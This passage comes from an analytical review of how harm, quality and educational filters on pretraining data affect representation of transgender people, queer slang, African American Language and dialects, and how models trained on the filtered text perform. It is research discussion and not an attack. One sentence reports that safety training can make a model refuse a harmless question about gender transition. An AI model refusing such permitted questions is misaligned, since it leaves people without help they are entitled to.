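| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama-Guard (after training) | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge (after training) | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (after training) | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Of the four pretraining filters, only C4's list flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. The slur list flagged them less often because it lacks vocabulary specific to transgender people. As a result, it filters out fewer transgender mentions, but it would presumably also miss much of the abuse aimed at transgender people.

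All three safety classifiers flagged transgender mentions more often. Their verdicts matched C4's list better than any other filter. The classifiers do not change the pretraining corpus, but they could suppress a model's output on subjects that a harm filter had already made rarer in its training data.

C4's list also flagged 61.4% of mentions of women and 66.9% of non-binary mentions, compared with 47.3% of mentions of men. The paper's text describes all three safety classifiers as more sensitive to non-binary mentions than to mentions of men, but its detailed results show lower rates for non-binary mentions with Llama-Guard (18.9%, against 19.4% for men) and MD-Judge (23.8%, against 31.3% for men).

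The most extreme result was for Central America. C4's list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mention the region or its people, and Llama-Guard flagged 95.9%, compared with 26.2% for other regions. The regional analysis used 9,975 sentences, without a published count for each region, but the percentages give a rough idea of the group sizes. The slur list flagged 0.2% of the Central American sentences, which implies a group of at least 400, because a single hit in a smaller group would be a higher percentage. The rates for Eastern Europe are all consistent with a group of only 63 sentences.

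Central America's result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of a tiny sample, but a few websites could have produced it. When a list of sexual vocabulary flags nearly every sentence about a region, a likely explanation is that many of the sentences come from adult sites that use nationalities as search labels. Dating sites seem to have had a similar effect on the religion words in FineWeb. If adult sites explain the result, the list mostly removed pornography, and the result is weak evidence of how the list treats ordinary writing about Guatemala or Honduras.

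### Which sentences the rates describe

According to the paper, the identity rates come from 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so 76.8% is the share of *flagged* transgender mentions that C4's list caught, not of all transgender mentions. The two measures can rank the groups in opposite orders. Suppose the filters together flag 50 of 1,000 transgender mentions, 38 of them through C4's list, and 100 of 1,000 cisgender mentions, 48 of them through the list. The list's rates are then 76% and 48% among flagged sentences but 3.8% and 4.8% among all sentences, so the list removes fewer transgender mentions than cisgender ones.

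However, the published rates do not quite fit this description. If every sentence had triggered at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but the rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%. Some sentences must have entered the set another way, perhaps through a looser cutoff for one of the classifiers.

The sentences were also far from typical. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied the same word list to sentences from Common Crawl that name a person, and the list removed only about 2% to 4% of the mentions. The list may well affect transgender people more than others, as the C4 study found for words about sexual orientation, but the 2026 rates don't show how much more.

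Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those a safety classifier had flagged. They wanted to keep a film review that compares a drag queen to the activist Sylvia Rivera, and a description of how doctors examine warts, which Dolma's classifier had flagged.

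Those percentages probably overstate how often the filters are wrong. The researchers chose many sentences on which the filters and safety classifiers disagreed, so obvious cases were underrepresented. The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.46). Similar sentences sometimes received opposite judgements. The students' comments favoured removing one advertisement for sex work because it objectified the workers, and keeping another because removing it would make sex workers less visible.

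### Harm and quality filters on the same pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared five harm filters with two reference-corpus filters, which were trained to select text resembling Wikipedia or the Reddit-linked pages of OpenWebText. They took five samples of about 103,000 pages each, identified the people named on each page, and looked up their gender in Wikidata before running the filters. The table combines the paper's separate figures for Western people and for people from former colonies or minorities.

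| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 21.5% |
| C4's word list | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| HateBase slur list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 21.4% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Quality, like Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Quality, like OpenWebText | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

C4's list, a harm filter, removed women's names almost twice as often as men's, but it removed so little text that the share of women's names fell by only 0.3 percentage points. The OpenWebText filter raised that share by 3.2 points. A developer who used both would end up with a larger share of women's names than in the unfiltered pages.

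Pornography explains part of the harm filters' effect on women. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose names the harm filters removed, though it was not among the five most common before filtering. The mix of occupations among Western men changed little.

Quality filtering increased the share of sentences that a harm filter had flagged. The Wikipedia filter kept 90.5% of flagged sentences and 85% of all sentences. The OpenWebText filter kept 69.3% of flagged sentences and 55% of all sentences, which raised the flagged share by about a quarter. One possible reason is that many flagged sentences were well-written and about difficult subjects. The slur list's most frequent matches included "slave", which occurs in history writing, and the phrase "married to".

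These results show that the two kinds of filter can shift a group's share in opposite directions, and that the quality filter can have the larger effect. But they cover only men and women well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, so they don't measure how either kind of filter affects the representation of transgender people or queer slang.

### Quality scores and queer slang

*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collects 3,405 sentences from Reddit, podcasts, and film and television subtitles. The sentences use more than 500 queer slang terms, such as "slay" (to do something impressively) and "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly). The researchers removed harmful sentences by hand, and 33 volunteers, most of them queer, checked a sample.

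Because all the remaining sentences are harmless, every flag from a toxicity classifier is an error. Dolma's classifier flagged 7.8% of them, and another version of HateBERT flagged 31.2%. Both sometimes flagged terms that are not slurs, such as "drag family". Dolma's classifier made fewer of these errors, but it also missed more harmful sentences. In a separate test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless sentences, it detected only 29% of the harmful ones, while that version of HateBERT detected 80%.

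To find out which kind of filter might keep slang out of a corpus, Veloso and colleagues scored the sentences with Dolma's own quality and toxicity filters. They then measured how well a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on Dolma, predicted the same sentences. Their measure is

bits per byte = −ℓ ÷ (B × ln 2)

where ℓ is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the text, and B is the text's length in bytes. As with perplexity, a lower value means a better fit. The researchers averaged the results for each term that had at least ten sentences.

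Quality scores correlated negatively with bits per byte, so the model was worse at predicting terms with low quality scores. Toxicity scores showed no significant correlation. In one place, the paper mistakenly says that filtering out low-quality examples leads to *lower* bits per byte, but its argument and the negative correlation both imply higher bits per byte. The text gives no coefficient, so the strength of the relationship is hard to judge.

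Veloso and colleagues suggest that quality filters, rather than toxicity filters, may keep queer slang out of training data. The correlation between low quality scores and difficulty of prediction fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. A term that people mostly use in fragmentary, chatty sentences would get low quality scores and be hard to predict even if Dolma's developers had removed none of those sentences. A quality classifier and a language model both respond to how ordinary a text is, so their scores can be correlated even if neither affects the other.

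The ten-sentence minimum also excluded many terms, since the dataset averages fewer than seven sentences per term. With few terms left, the analysis could have missed an effect of toxicity filtering. Better evidence would come from counting each term in the corpus before and after each filter, or from training one model with the quality filter and one without.

The researchers also tested models trained on 25 mixes of data. Models trained on mixes that included Common Crawl text generally predicted queer slang better than those trained on mixes that included FineWeb text. FineWeb also comes from Common Crawl, so differences in processing are a plausible cause. But the mixes may differ in other ways too, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any single filter.

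With every mix, the models did worst on slang from non-binary and drag communities. They also did worse on terms from African-American and Latine communities than on terms with no specified ethnic origin. Many drag terms, including "shade" and "slay", began among African-American drag performers and trans people, so a filter that removes AAL probably removes some queer slang too.

Across the 25 mixes, models that predicted queer slang better tended to show more bias on WinoQueer, a test of prejudice against queer people, though the correlation was not statistically significant (−0.34, p = 0.09). The researchers suspect that corpora with more queer vocabulary also contain more hostile or stereotyped text about queer people. When they trained a model further on their own harmless sentences, its fit to the slang improved from 1.61 to 1.34 bits per byte and its bias score fell. The content of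 the text that uses these words therefore matters, as well as how often they appear.

### What an educational classifier probably does

No published study appears to have tested FineWeb-Edu's classifier on queer slang or on pages about gender identity, so its effect has to be inferred from related evidence.

The classifier has no list of forbidden words, so a clear explanation of how hormone therapy works, or a history of the gay rights movement, could score 3 or more even if it contains words that would have excluded it from C4. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists a blocklist of adult web addresses among FineWeb's earlier filters. That blocklist should not remove a news report on same-sex marriage, but it could remove a whole site that its compilers wrongly classed as adult.

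Slang probably fares much worse. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that the classifier favours an encyclopaedic style. It also sharply reduces comment sections and pages about social life, where queer slang is common. The classifier would probably reject a thread in which friends praise each other's outfits, even if Llama's ratings showed no prejudice against queer people, because the thread teaches no school subject.

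If this reasoning is right, educational filtering could increase the share of encyclopaedic and medical pages about queer people and reduce the share of their everyday conversation. Counting "transgender" or "non-binary" in FineWeb-Edu might then make coverage look good, even if the corpus contained very little of how queer people talk among themselves.

A single educational score may also combine the two reasons for removal, harm and low quality. Penedo and colleagues asked Llama to rate pages by their usefulness for school-level teaching, so it might have given even an excellent explanation of sexual orientation a low score by treating the subject as unsuitable for children. A search for banned words would not reveal that the score reflected a judgement about harm rather than quality.

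Researchers could check for this by comparing the scores of pages on sexual health with those of pages on other health topics that match in length and style. Testing the effect on slang would take more work, because many of the terms also have everyday meanings. "Read" and "mother" are queer slang, for example, but most of the 197,958 sentences that Veloso and colleagues first collected used such words in their ordinary sense. Counting these words in FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu would therefore mostly capture their ordinary uses.

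## What models trained on the filtered text gain and lose

Counting topics, words and dialects in a corpus does not show what a model learns from it. *How far can bias go?* (2024) offers some evidence that a corpus's imbalances reach the model. The study traced links between gender and occupation from the Dolma corpus into the output of a model trained on it, and found that they were stronger in the output than in the corpus. For FineWeb-Edu, the most direct evidence comes from tests of how well models predict different kinds of text.

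### Perplexity

The usual measure is perplexity. If a text has T tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gives to each token in turn,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) ÷ T)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. Picking at random from four options each time would give the same perplexity. A second model that gives every token half as much probability has a perplexity of 8, so doubling the perplexity means halving the typical probability of the right token.

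### The Paloma comparison

Penedo and colleagues measured perplexity on Paloma, a collection of test texts that ranges from research papers to 4chan. They used six checkpoints (saved copies) of models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu. The models had 1.71 billion parameters, shared the same design and tokenizer, and differed only in their training text.

| Test text | FineWeb model | FineWeb-Edu model | Change |
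|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 | −28% |
| Other academic papers | 12.2 | 10.2 | −16% |
| Code on GitHub | 5.6 | 5.2 | −7% |
| Wikipedia | 8.7 | 8.6 | −2% |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 | +8% |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 | +25% |
| Common Crawl pages | 14.5 | 18.3 | +26% |
| White-aligned tweets | 98.5 | 192.4 | +95% |
| AAL-aligned tweets | 246.9 | 575.1 | +133% |

The FineWeb-Edu model is better at academic text and code, and worse at almost everything people write informally.

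Although the overall gain on Wikipedia is small, the effect varies widely by subject. In a set of Wikipedia articles sorted by subject, perplexity fell by 22% for mathematics, 16% for nutrition and 15% for regional history, but rose by 30% for sports and recreation and 39% for arts and entertainment. All these articles have the encyclopaedic style that the filter favours, so style cannot explain the losses. The losses match the topics that the filter cuts most, which suggests that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu learns less about entertainment.

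Penedo and colleagues skipped decontamination, the usual step of removing training pages that also appear in the test, because they wanted to measure how well each corpus covers each domain, and containing the test pages counts as coverage. But this makes it harder to tell what the models learned in general. Some of the Common Crawl test pages may be in FineWeb and missing from FineWeb-Edu, which would give the FineWeb model an advantage because it had seen those exact pages. This probably isn't the main cause of the gap between the two models, because in the experiment by Wettig and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu's filter raised perplexity on held-out web text by a similar amount, 21%.

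### Tweets in two varieties of English

Both sets of tweets come from the collection that Blodgett and colleagues sorted with their dialect model. Perplexity rose by a factor of 2.33 on the AAL-aligned tweets and 1.95 on the white-aligned ones. The typical probability of the correct token therefore fell to 43% of its earlier value on the AAL-aligned tweets and 51% on the white-aligned ones.

Educational filtering raised perplexity by a factor of 1.95 on white-aligned tweets and 2.33 on AAL-aligned tweets. If the increase on white-aligned tweets comes from having less informal text in the corpus, then most of the damage is common to both varieties, and the extra loss for AAL is a factor of only about 1.19 (2.33 ÷ 1.95). Before educational filtering, the FineWeb model's perplexity was already 2.5 times as high on AAL-aligned tweets as on white-aligned ones, and the filter widened that gap to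 3.0 times.

The extra factor of 1.19 is much smaller than the roughly 31-fold fall in the share of documents labelled as AAL, probably in part because FineWeb contained so little AAL that its model learned little of it even without the educational filter. The two varieties also share most of their words and grammar, which a model can learn from either.

The size of the extra loss is uncertain. The paper gives no margins of error, nobody matched the two sets of tweets by subject, and the labels depend on individual words rather than on who wrote the tweet. Respelled words also tend to break into more tokens, which affects the perplexity of AAL independently of the filter. Both models used the same tokenizer, so comparing 2.5 with 3.0 is safer than relying on either number alone.

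### Misogynist forums

Paloma also includes text from nine misogynist forums and communities, among them sites for "incels" (men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate) and pickup artists. Perplexity rose on all nine, by 14% to 32%. The FineWeb-Edu model also generally did worse on 4chan and on Gab, a social network popular with the far right.

The filter thus makes the model worse at predicting hostile text as well as the everyday writing of groups that are already scarce in the corpus. Predicting hostile forums badly could be a benefit, since the model may be less likely to imitate them. The average rise on the nine forums was about 22%, slightly less than the 25% on Reddit as a whole, so there is no sign that the filter selects against hostility in particular. It seems to remove online conversation in general, including misogynist conversation.

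### Larger models

All these figures come from models that are tiny by current standards, and the effects of filtering can change with size. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models trained on FineWeb-Edu with models trained on RefinedWeb, a more broadly filtered web corpus, on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The FineWeb-Edu model was 5.0 percentage points more accurate at 240 million parameters but 4.4 points less accurate at 1 billion.

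*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that larger models trained on an unfiltered pool eventually overtook those trained on filtered versions of it. The larger the model, the earlier in training this happened. The filters kept between 2.1% and about half of the pool. If educational filters behave the same way, a developer who uses one for a large model loses informal and minority text for a smaller benefit than Hugging Face measured, or for none. Nobody appears to have repeated the Paloma comparison with larger models, so the gap between the two kinds of tweet might shrink or grow with model size.

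### The missing test of bias and toxicity

No published study appears to have compared social bias or toxicity in two models that differ only in whether their web text passed an educational filter. Penedo and colleagues tested their models on knowledge, reasoning and perplexity, and looked for social bias only in the text. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares two well-matched models, one trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and the other on 350 billion tokens of DCLM's corpus, but on knowledge and common sense rather than bias or toxicity.

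*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) states, in a remark about earlier literature, that educational filtering is associated with lower toxicity, though harmful examples remain. It doesn't measure this itself. *DataComp-LM* reports that a model trained on the DCLM corpus produced toxic text about as often as Llama and Mistral models and scored similarly on two bias tests. However, those models differ in much more than their filters, and DCLM's filter doesn't rate educational value.

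Quality filtering makes text look cleaner, but in controlled experiments it increased models' toxic output while improving most other results. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile. They filtered one set of versions with the reference-corpus filter from Google's PaLM, which favors text like Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. To measure toxicity, they had the models continue prompts about gender, race and religion, and counted the continuations that a toxicity classifier flagged.

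Books may partly explain why quality filtering increased toxic output. They scored high on quality but contained more profanity and sex than the other sources, and removing them from the Pile reduced toxic output by about 6%. But removing the highest-quality pages also increased toxic output, so the researchers concluded that a single quality score can't explain the effect. An educational filter might well do better, since erotic fiction would score low on usefulness for teaching schoolchildren.

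The closest older parallel to a choice between reference text and the broad web is a study of BERT, a small model that fills in missing words. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, trained versions with 11 to 110 million parameters on Wikipedia, on Common Crawl text, or on both. They measured two things:

- **Gender and occupation.** As the models grew, those trained on Wikipedia linked occupations slightly more strongly to one gender, while those trained on Common Crawl did so less.
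- **Negative descriptions.** Models trained on Common Crawl completed sentences about 50 identity groups, such as Muslims and deaf people, most negatively. Models trained on Wikipedia did so least.

The training text showed similar differences. Wikipedia had fewer negative sentences about nearly every group than Common Crawl, but it linked "professor" and "teacher" more strongly to masculine pronouns. The traditional gender associations in FineWeb-Edu's text suggest that models trained on it would show a similar gender stereotype. But FineWeb-Edu is much more varied than Wikipedia, and BERT differs greatly from current models, so this is a hypothesis to test.

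A researcher could test this without training new models, because Penedo and colleagues released theirs, including the pair trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. The researcher could give both models the same sentence openings about different groups and compare the completions. Question-based bias tests would be less suitable, because models this small often score close to chance.

### Fit, stereotypes and usefulness

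Even a complete set of such tests would not show whether filtering makes a model better or worse for a particular group. That depends on at least three outcomes: how well the model predicts the group's language, what it writes about the group, and how much it helps the group's members.

Models that fit text better can also stereotype more. When *StereoSet* (2020) compared early language models, those that were better at modelling language also tended to choose stereotyped sentences more often. Its researchers point out that real-world text contains stereotypes, so a model that learns the text well learns those too. Veloso and colleagues' results for queer slang suggest the same pattern. Adding AAL-labelled web text to a corpus might likewise lower perplexity on AAL and teach the model more caricature.

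Usefulness depends on knowledge as well as language. If someone asks in AAL whether two medicines are safe together, the model has to understand the question, know about the medicines, and answer respectfully. Educational filtering probably improves the model's knowledge of medicines, since perplexity on Wikipedia's public health articles fell by 8%. It probably also makes the question harder for the model to understand, and its effect on respect is unknown. For an AAL speaker who writes to the model in standard English, the gain in knowledge might be all that matters. No published study appears to have measured the net effect for AAL speakers.

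Poor fit might also affect how a model treats people. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) found that models' answers were more biased when prompts contained the kinds of mistakes language learners make. Fine-tuning a model on about 9,000 examples with errors reduced this increase on two bias tests, compared with fine-tuning on the same examples without errors. A model trained on little AAL might show a similar increase in bias when prompted in it, although AAL is not a collection of errors.

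### How later training changes the result

People rarely use a model straight after pretraining. Developers first fine-tune it on example answers, then usually train it further on people's preferences and on tasks with checkable solutions. Each step can change all three outcomes. For example, fine-tuning on queer slang improved a model's fit to that slang. Safety training can make a model refuse a harmless question about gender transition, which makes it less useful to the person asking, even if it knows the subject well.

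Later training often reduces toxicity. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to follow instructions, such as Mistral 7B Instruct, produced less toxic text than their base models. The evidence on stereotypes is more mixed. *EuroGEST* (2025) tested gender stereotypes in 30 languages and found that instruction tuning did not consistently reduce them, and some models got worse.

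OLMo 3's developers published a copy of the model after each training stage, so researchers can compare the stages. Gadhia and colleagues asked these versions for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. After fine-tuning on example answers, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times those of the pretrained model, and by the last stage they were 3.1 times. The model still associated some jobs with men and others with women. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) used the OLMo models to assess job applicants and found that fine-tuning on example answers removed a small difference by race but worsened a bias by age.

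*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that the neurons most associated with social bias in OLMo 3 stayed almost the same across eight stages of later training. The researchers conclude that this training hardly changes how the model encodes bias. Their result is consistent with the persistence of occupational stereotypes, although training could still change how strongly those neurons affect what the model writes.

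Later training can also hide differences that come from pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on a mix that included FineWeb-Edu, and for some models they added text meant to teach safe behaviour. Before any later training, the standard model, which did not get the added text, completed 44% of harmful prompts, so largely educational data had not made it safe. After safety training, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary mathematics problems, the standard model's rate of compliance with harmful requests nearly quadrupled, while the rate for models trained on the safety text rose only slightly.

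In the same experiments, keeping only the safest pages made matters worse, raising compliance after the mathematics training from 38.8% to 43.8%. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly found that adding toxic text to the pretraining data of 1-billion-parameter models made their output more toxic at first, but made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards with less harm to the models' other abilities.

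Neither study compared educational text with the broad web or measured stereotypes about particular groups. But they show that a bias test on finished chatbots could miss an effect of filtering, and that a test on pretrained models could show the effect in the wrong direction. A fair comparison would give the FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models identical later training and test them before that training, after it, and again after some unrelated fine-tuning.

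## How later corpora use educational scores

FineWeb-Edu's filter leaves too little text for some large models, so developers of later corpora had a practical reason to loosen it. Some of these models train on 15 trillion tokens, while FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) report in *Nemotron-CC* that only about 0.2 trillion would remain after removing near-duplicates across the whole corpus. They also cite evidence that repeating text brings little benefit after about four passes. Several later corpora therefore keep much more text, mostly to increase volume rather than to restore any group's writing.

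### Combining classifiers in Nemotron-CC

Su and colleagues at NVIDIA compared the pages that FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers selected from a single 2021 crawl. Together the classifiers selected 11.4 million pages, but only 10% of these were selected by both. DCLM's classifier accepted 22% of the pages that FineWeb-Edu's accepted, only about twice the share expected by chance, since it accepts roughly 11% of all text.

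The two classifiers also favour different websites. Their lists of the 1,000 domains with the most selected pages had only 368 domains in common. Britannica and Wikipedia ranked high on the list for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, while LiveJournal and FanFiction.net ranked high on the list for DCLM's. A domain missing from one list may have ranked just below 1,000th, so the overlap in pages is better evidence of disagreement than the overlap in domains.

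Since each classifier misses most of what the other counts as good, the researchers combined several. They used DCLM's classifier and NVIDIA's two educational classifiers, which imitate ratings by Mixtral and Nemotron. They left out FineWeb-Edu's own because of the licence on Llama's ratings. Each classifier sorts the pages into 20 equal bands, numbered 0 to 19, and a page gets the highest of its three bands:

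final score = max(band₁, band₂, band₃)

The top band would hold 5% of the pages if the classifiers agreed completely and 15% if they never agreed. It holds 12.6% of the tokens, which suggests that they seldom agree about the best pages.

To compare the classifiers, the researchers trained models with 8 billion parameters on one trillion tokens each, using the text that each method rated highly in 13 crawls.

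| Classifier | Text rated high | MMLU | Average of nine other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 55.4 | 59.0 |
| DCLM | 11% | 56.0 | 58.4 |
| NVIDIA, Mixtral ratings | 9% | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron ratings | 14% | 54.9 | 58.0 |
| Highest of three | 25% | 56.4 | 59.4 |

Taking the best of the three classifiers' scores keeps three times as much text as FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone and does at least as well on average. Blogs and forum threads that an educational score would reject can get in if DCLM's classifier ranks them highly, but a page that all three classifiers rank low does not benefit. African American Language is scarce in both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, so combining the scores would probably do little to increase its representation.

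### Rewriting low-scoring text

The released corpus also includes text with low scores, but the researchers filtered it more strictly. Older rules about length, repetition and perplexity had removed 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored at 3 or more. The researchers stopped applying those rules to high-scoring pages but kept them for the rest, so an unusual page with a low score can still be removed.

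They then had a 12-billion-parameter model, Mistral NeMo, rewrite the lowest-scoring 9% of the text in the style of Wikipedia. The release contains both the originals and the rewrites. In a test run, replacing the originals with the rewritten text raised the average score by about 1.5 points but lowered the MMLU score from 48.2 to 47.1. The researchers suspect that the rewriting introduced some errors, but did not check its accuracy.

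Rewriting preserves the subject matter of text about a group but removes the dialect from text by its members. For example, a forum post in African American Language about repairing a car would still be about car repair but would lose its dialect, and a count of topics in the finished corpus would not show the loss.

Su and colleagues kept low-scoring text in their corpus but did not train their main model on it. For that model's run of 15 trillion tokens, their longest, they left out both original and rewritten text from the two lowest of their five quality levels. These levels hold about 30% of the original text. The model scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which had trained on as many tokens.

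*From Data to Device* (2026) describes how the developers of ELMOD, a small German model, scored German text for educational value and rephrased pages that came close to a high score. This keeps the content of borderline pages but again loses their original wording.

### Choosing by subject and type in Essential-Web

With a single score, a developer can only make a corpus stricter or looser. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, instead describes 24 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text in which every one of the 23.6 billion documents has labels in 12 categories. They include:

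- the subject, at three levels of detail (science, mathematics, algebra)
- the type of page
- the depth of reasoning, the technical correctness and the education a reader needs
- errors made when extracting the text from the web page

Qwen2.5-32B labelled a sample of the corpus, and a model with half a billion parameters was trained to reproduce its labels. The smaller model then labelled the whole corpus, which took about 90,000 GPU-hours on AMD MI300X chips. Anyone can now use these labels to select a smaller corpus with a short database query.

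One of the published filters, Top Math, selects mathematics pages that show reasoning and are technically correct, yielding 29 billion tokens. The researchers further trained a 2.3-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on web text, on various collections. After training on Top Math, the model solved 21.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. It solved 26.4% after training on FineMath 3+, a collection built with a purpose-made mathematics classifier, and 4.8% after training on more general text from DCLM. Collections made with similar filters for science, medicine and web pages about code outperformed the best earlier open collections.

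Whether this approach widens or narrows a corpus depends on how a developer uses the labels. They could be used to keep sewing tutorials or discussions about parenting, which FineWeb-Edu's threshold mostly removes. But none of the 12 categories covers who wrote a page or in which variety of English. Labels such as "technical correctness" also depend on Qwen's judgement, which could put informal writing at a disadvantage, as an educational rating can.

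### The Romanian corpus

Developers who build an educational filter for another language usually reuse FineWeb-Edu's prompt, including its school-based criteria. The scores also reflect what the rating model learned about education, probably more from English than from the language it is rating.

Before building FineWeb2-Edu-Ro, Negoiță and colleagues tested how accurately 12 models rated 100 texts using an English prompt and its Romanian translation. Ten of the 12 made larger errors with the Romanian prompt. On a scale of 0 to 5, Llama-3-70B, whose ratings define FineWeb-Edu, had a typical error of 1.4 points with the English prompt and 1.6 with the Romanian one. The smallest error, about 1.0, came from Google's Gemma 3 12B with the Romanian prompt, so the researchers used that model to rate a million pages.

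The test could not show whether the criteria themselves suit Romania. Fifty of the texts were Romanian pages that a single student had scored, and the other 50 were translations from FineWeb-Edu that kept the scores of its English classifier. A model therefore did well partly by reproducing that classifier's scores.

The researchers published the topic shares only as charts, but they describe the main differences between the Romanian and English corpora, which go beyond food and science.

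| Topic | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Food and dining | Similar in both | Higher in Romanian |
| Finance and business | Higher in Romanian | Higher in Romanian |
| Science, mathematics and technology | No difference noted | Much lower in Romanian |
| Health, politics | Higher in Romanian | No difference noted |
| Software, education and jobs | Higher in English | No difference noted |

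The filter also raised the reading level. More than 80% of the unfiltered Romanian pages were at primary or middle-school level. Although the prompt's highest scores are for material aimed at schoolchildren, filtering removed most of the preschool and primary pages and increased the share of more advanced ones. One possible reason is that many pages at the lowest levels are short and plain and have no educational content.

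Llama 2 7B scored higher on Romanian versions of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag after further training on about 6 billion tokens of the filtered text than after training on the same amount of unfiltered text. These tests are translated from English, so they measure the kind of knowledge that the English prompt was designed to find. The comparison is also limited to one run per dataset. The threshold of 3.5 keeps only 9.2 billion tokens, while a threshold of 3 would have kept 15.2 billion.

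### The Arabic corpus

*ArabicWeb-Edu* (Hawasly, Mohiuddin et al., 2025) kept the prompt in English and changed little except to say that the page is in Arabic. Qwen2.5-72B rated a million Arabic pages, and a small multilingual classifier was trained on the ratings. Qwen gave 23% of the pages a score of 3 or more, whereas Llama did so for 9% of the English pages in Hugging Face's test sample. Either the Arabic pages are more educational or Qwen scores more generously, and the same score does not mean the same thing in both corpora.

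The researchers removed only pages that scored 0 or 1. Qwen gave 26% of the pages those scores, but the classifier often scores a 1 as a 2. Its published error rates imply that it would remove only about 17% of pages like those in the sample, whereas FineWeb-Edu's threshold removes 92%.

To test the filter, Hawasly and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on Arabic, English and code, one with filtered Arabic web text and one with unfiltered. The model trained on filtered text scored higher on most tests in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. The largest gain was on a test of Arab culture and values, from 49.1 to 55.3, which counts somewhat against the worry that a borrowed prompt removes local culture. Results on dialect tests were mixed, and the researchers suspect that the filter had removed dialect text. Two of the tests exist in three varieties, and the table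 gives the change in points for each.

| Test | Standard Arabic | Egyptian | Levantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU (exam knowledge) | +0.8 | +1.5 | +6.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | −1.0 | −0.5 | −2.1 |

In all three varieties, scores rose for exam knowledge and fell for everyday common sense, much as strict thresholds hurt PIQA in English. The direction of the change therefore depended on the test, not the variety. The filter may still have removed a lot of dialect text, since little dialect writing resembles a school lesson, but these scores are weak evidence of that. Counting dialect pages before and after filtering would show whether it did.

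The researchers warn that criteria designed for English may not capture what counts as educational in different Arab societies. They also describe the pages rated 0 as mostly harmful or explicit, so the lowest score acts partly as a harm filter. Their examples of pages rated 0 include a news report about an assault on a gay man, while a report about a foiled car bombing got a 2. The first report describes attackers stripping their victim, which might explain its score. Two pages are too few to show how Qwen rates pages about gay people in general, but the difference is a reason to check.

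Other Arabic projects have made explicit choices about dialect:

- **Only the standard variety.** *AQL-Lite* (2026) describes a corpus that keeps only text that a classifier accepts as Modern Standard Arabic. This step alone removed 50 billion of 325 billion tokens.
- **Added dialect text.** The developers of Jais 2 relaxed their cleaning rules and added about 600 million tokens in 17 dialect variants, according to *Jais 2* (2026). That is only about 0.1% of its 624 billion Arabic tokens, although the rest may contain some dialect too.
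- **Rules switched off.** *Jais 3* (2026) reports that the project's default rules removed every document in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. With three rules switched off, the loss fell to 4.6%.

Simple rules about characters and common words removed the Arabizi text, so a developer who replaced only the educational classifier would not have recovered any of it.

### Open models in 2025 and 2026

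Some developers still use FineWeb-Edu's original cutoff, a score of at least 3. The developers of OPEN-1B, a small model with a fully documented training run, mixed the pages that met it with DCLM's corpus (*OPEN-1B*, 2026). The mixture brings back some of the blogs and discussions that the educational score removes. The Japanese developers of LLM-jp-4 objected to the licence on Llama's output, so they repeated the whole procedure with Qwen3-32B and scored all 24.5 billion FineWeb documents again (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026).

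*Edu-QuRating* (2026) narrows the selection further. It rates pages already in a version of FineWeb-Edu for factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, and keeps those above the median on all three. At most half of the pages can pass, and only an eighth would if the ratings were independent.

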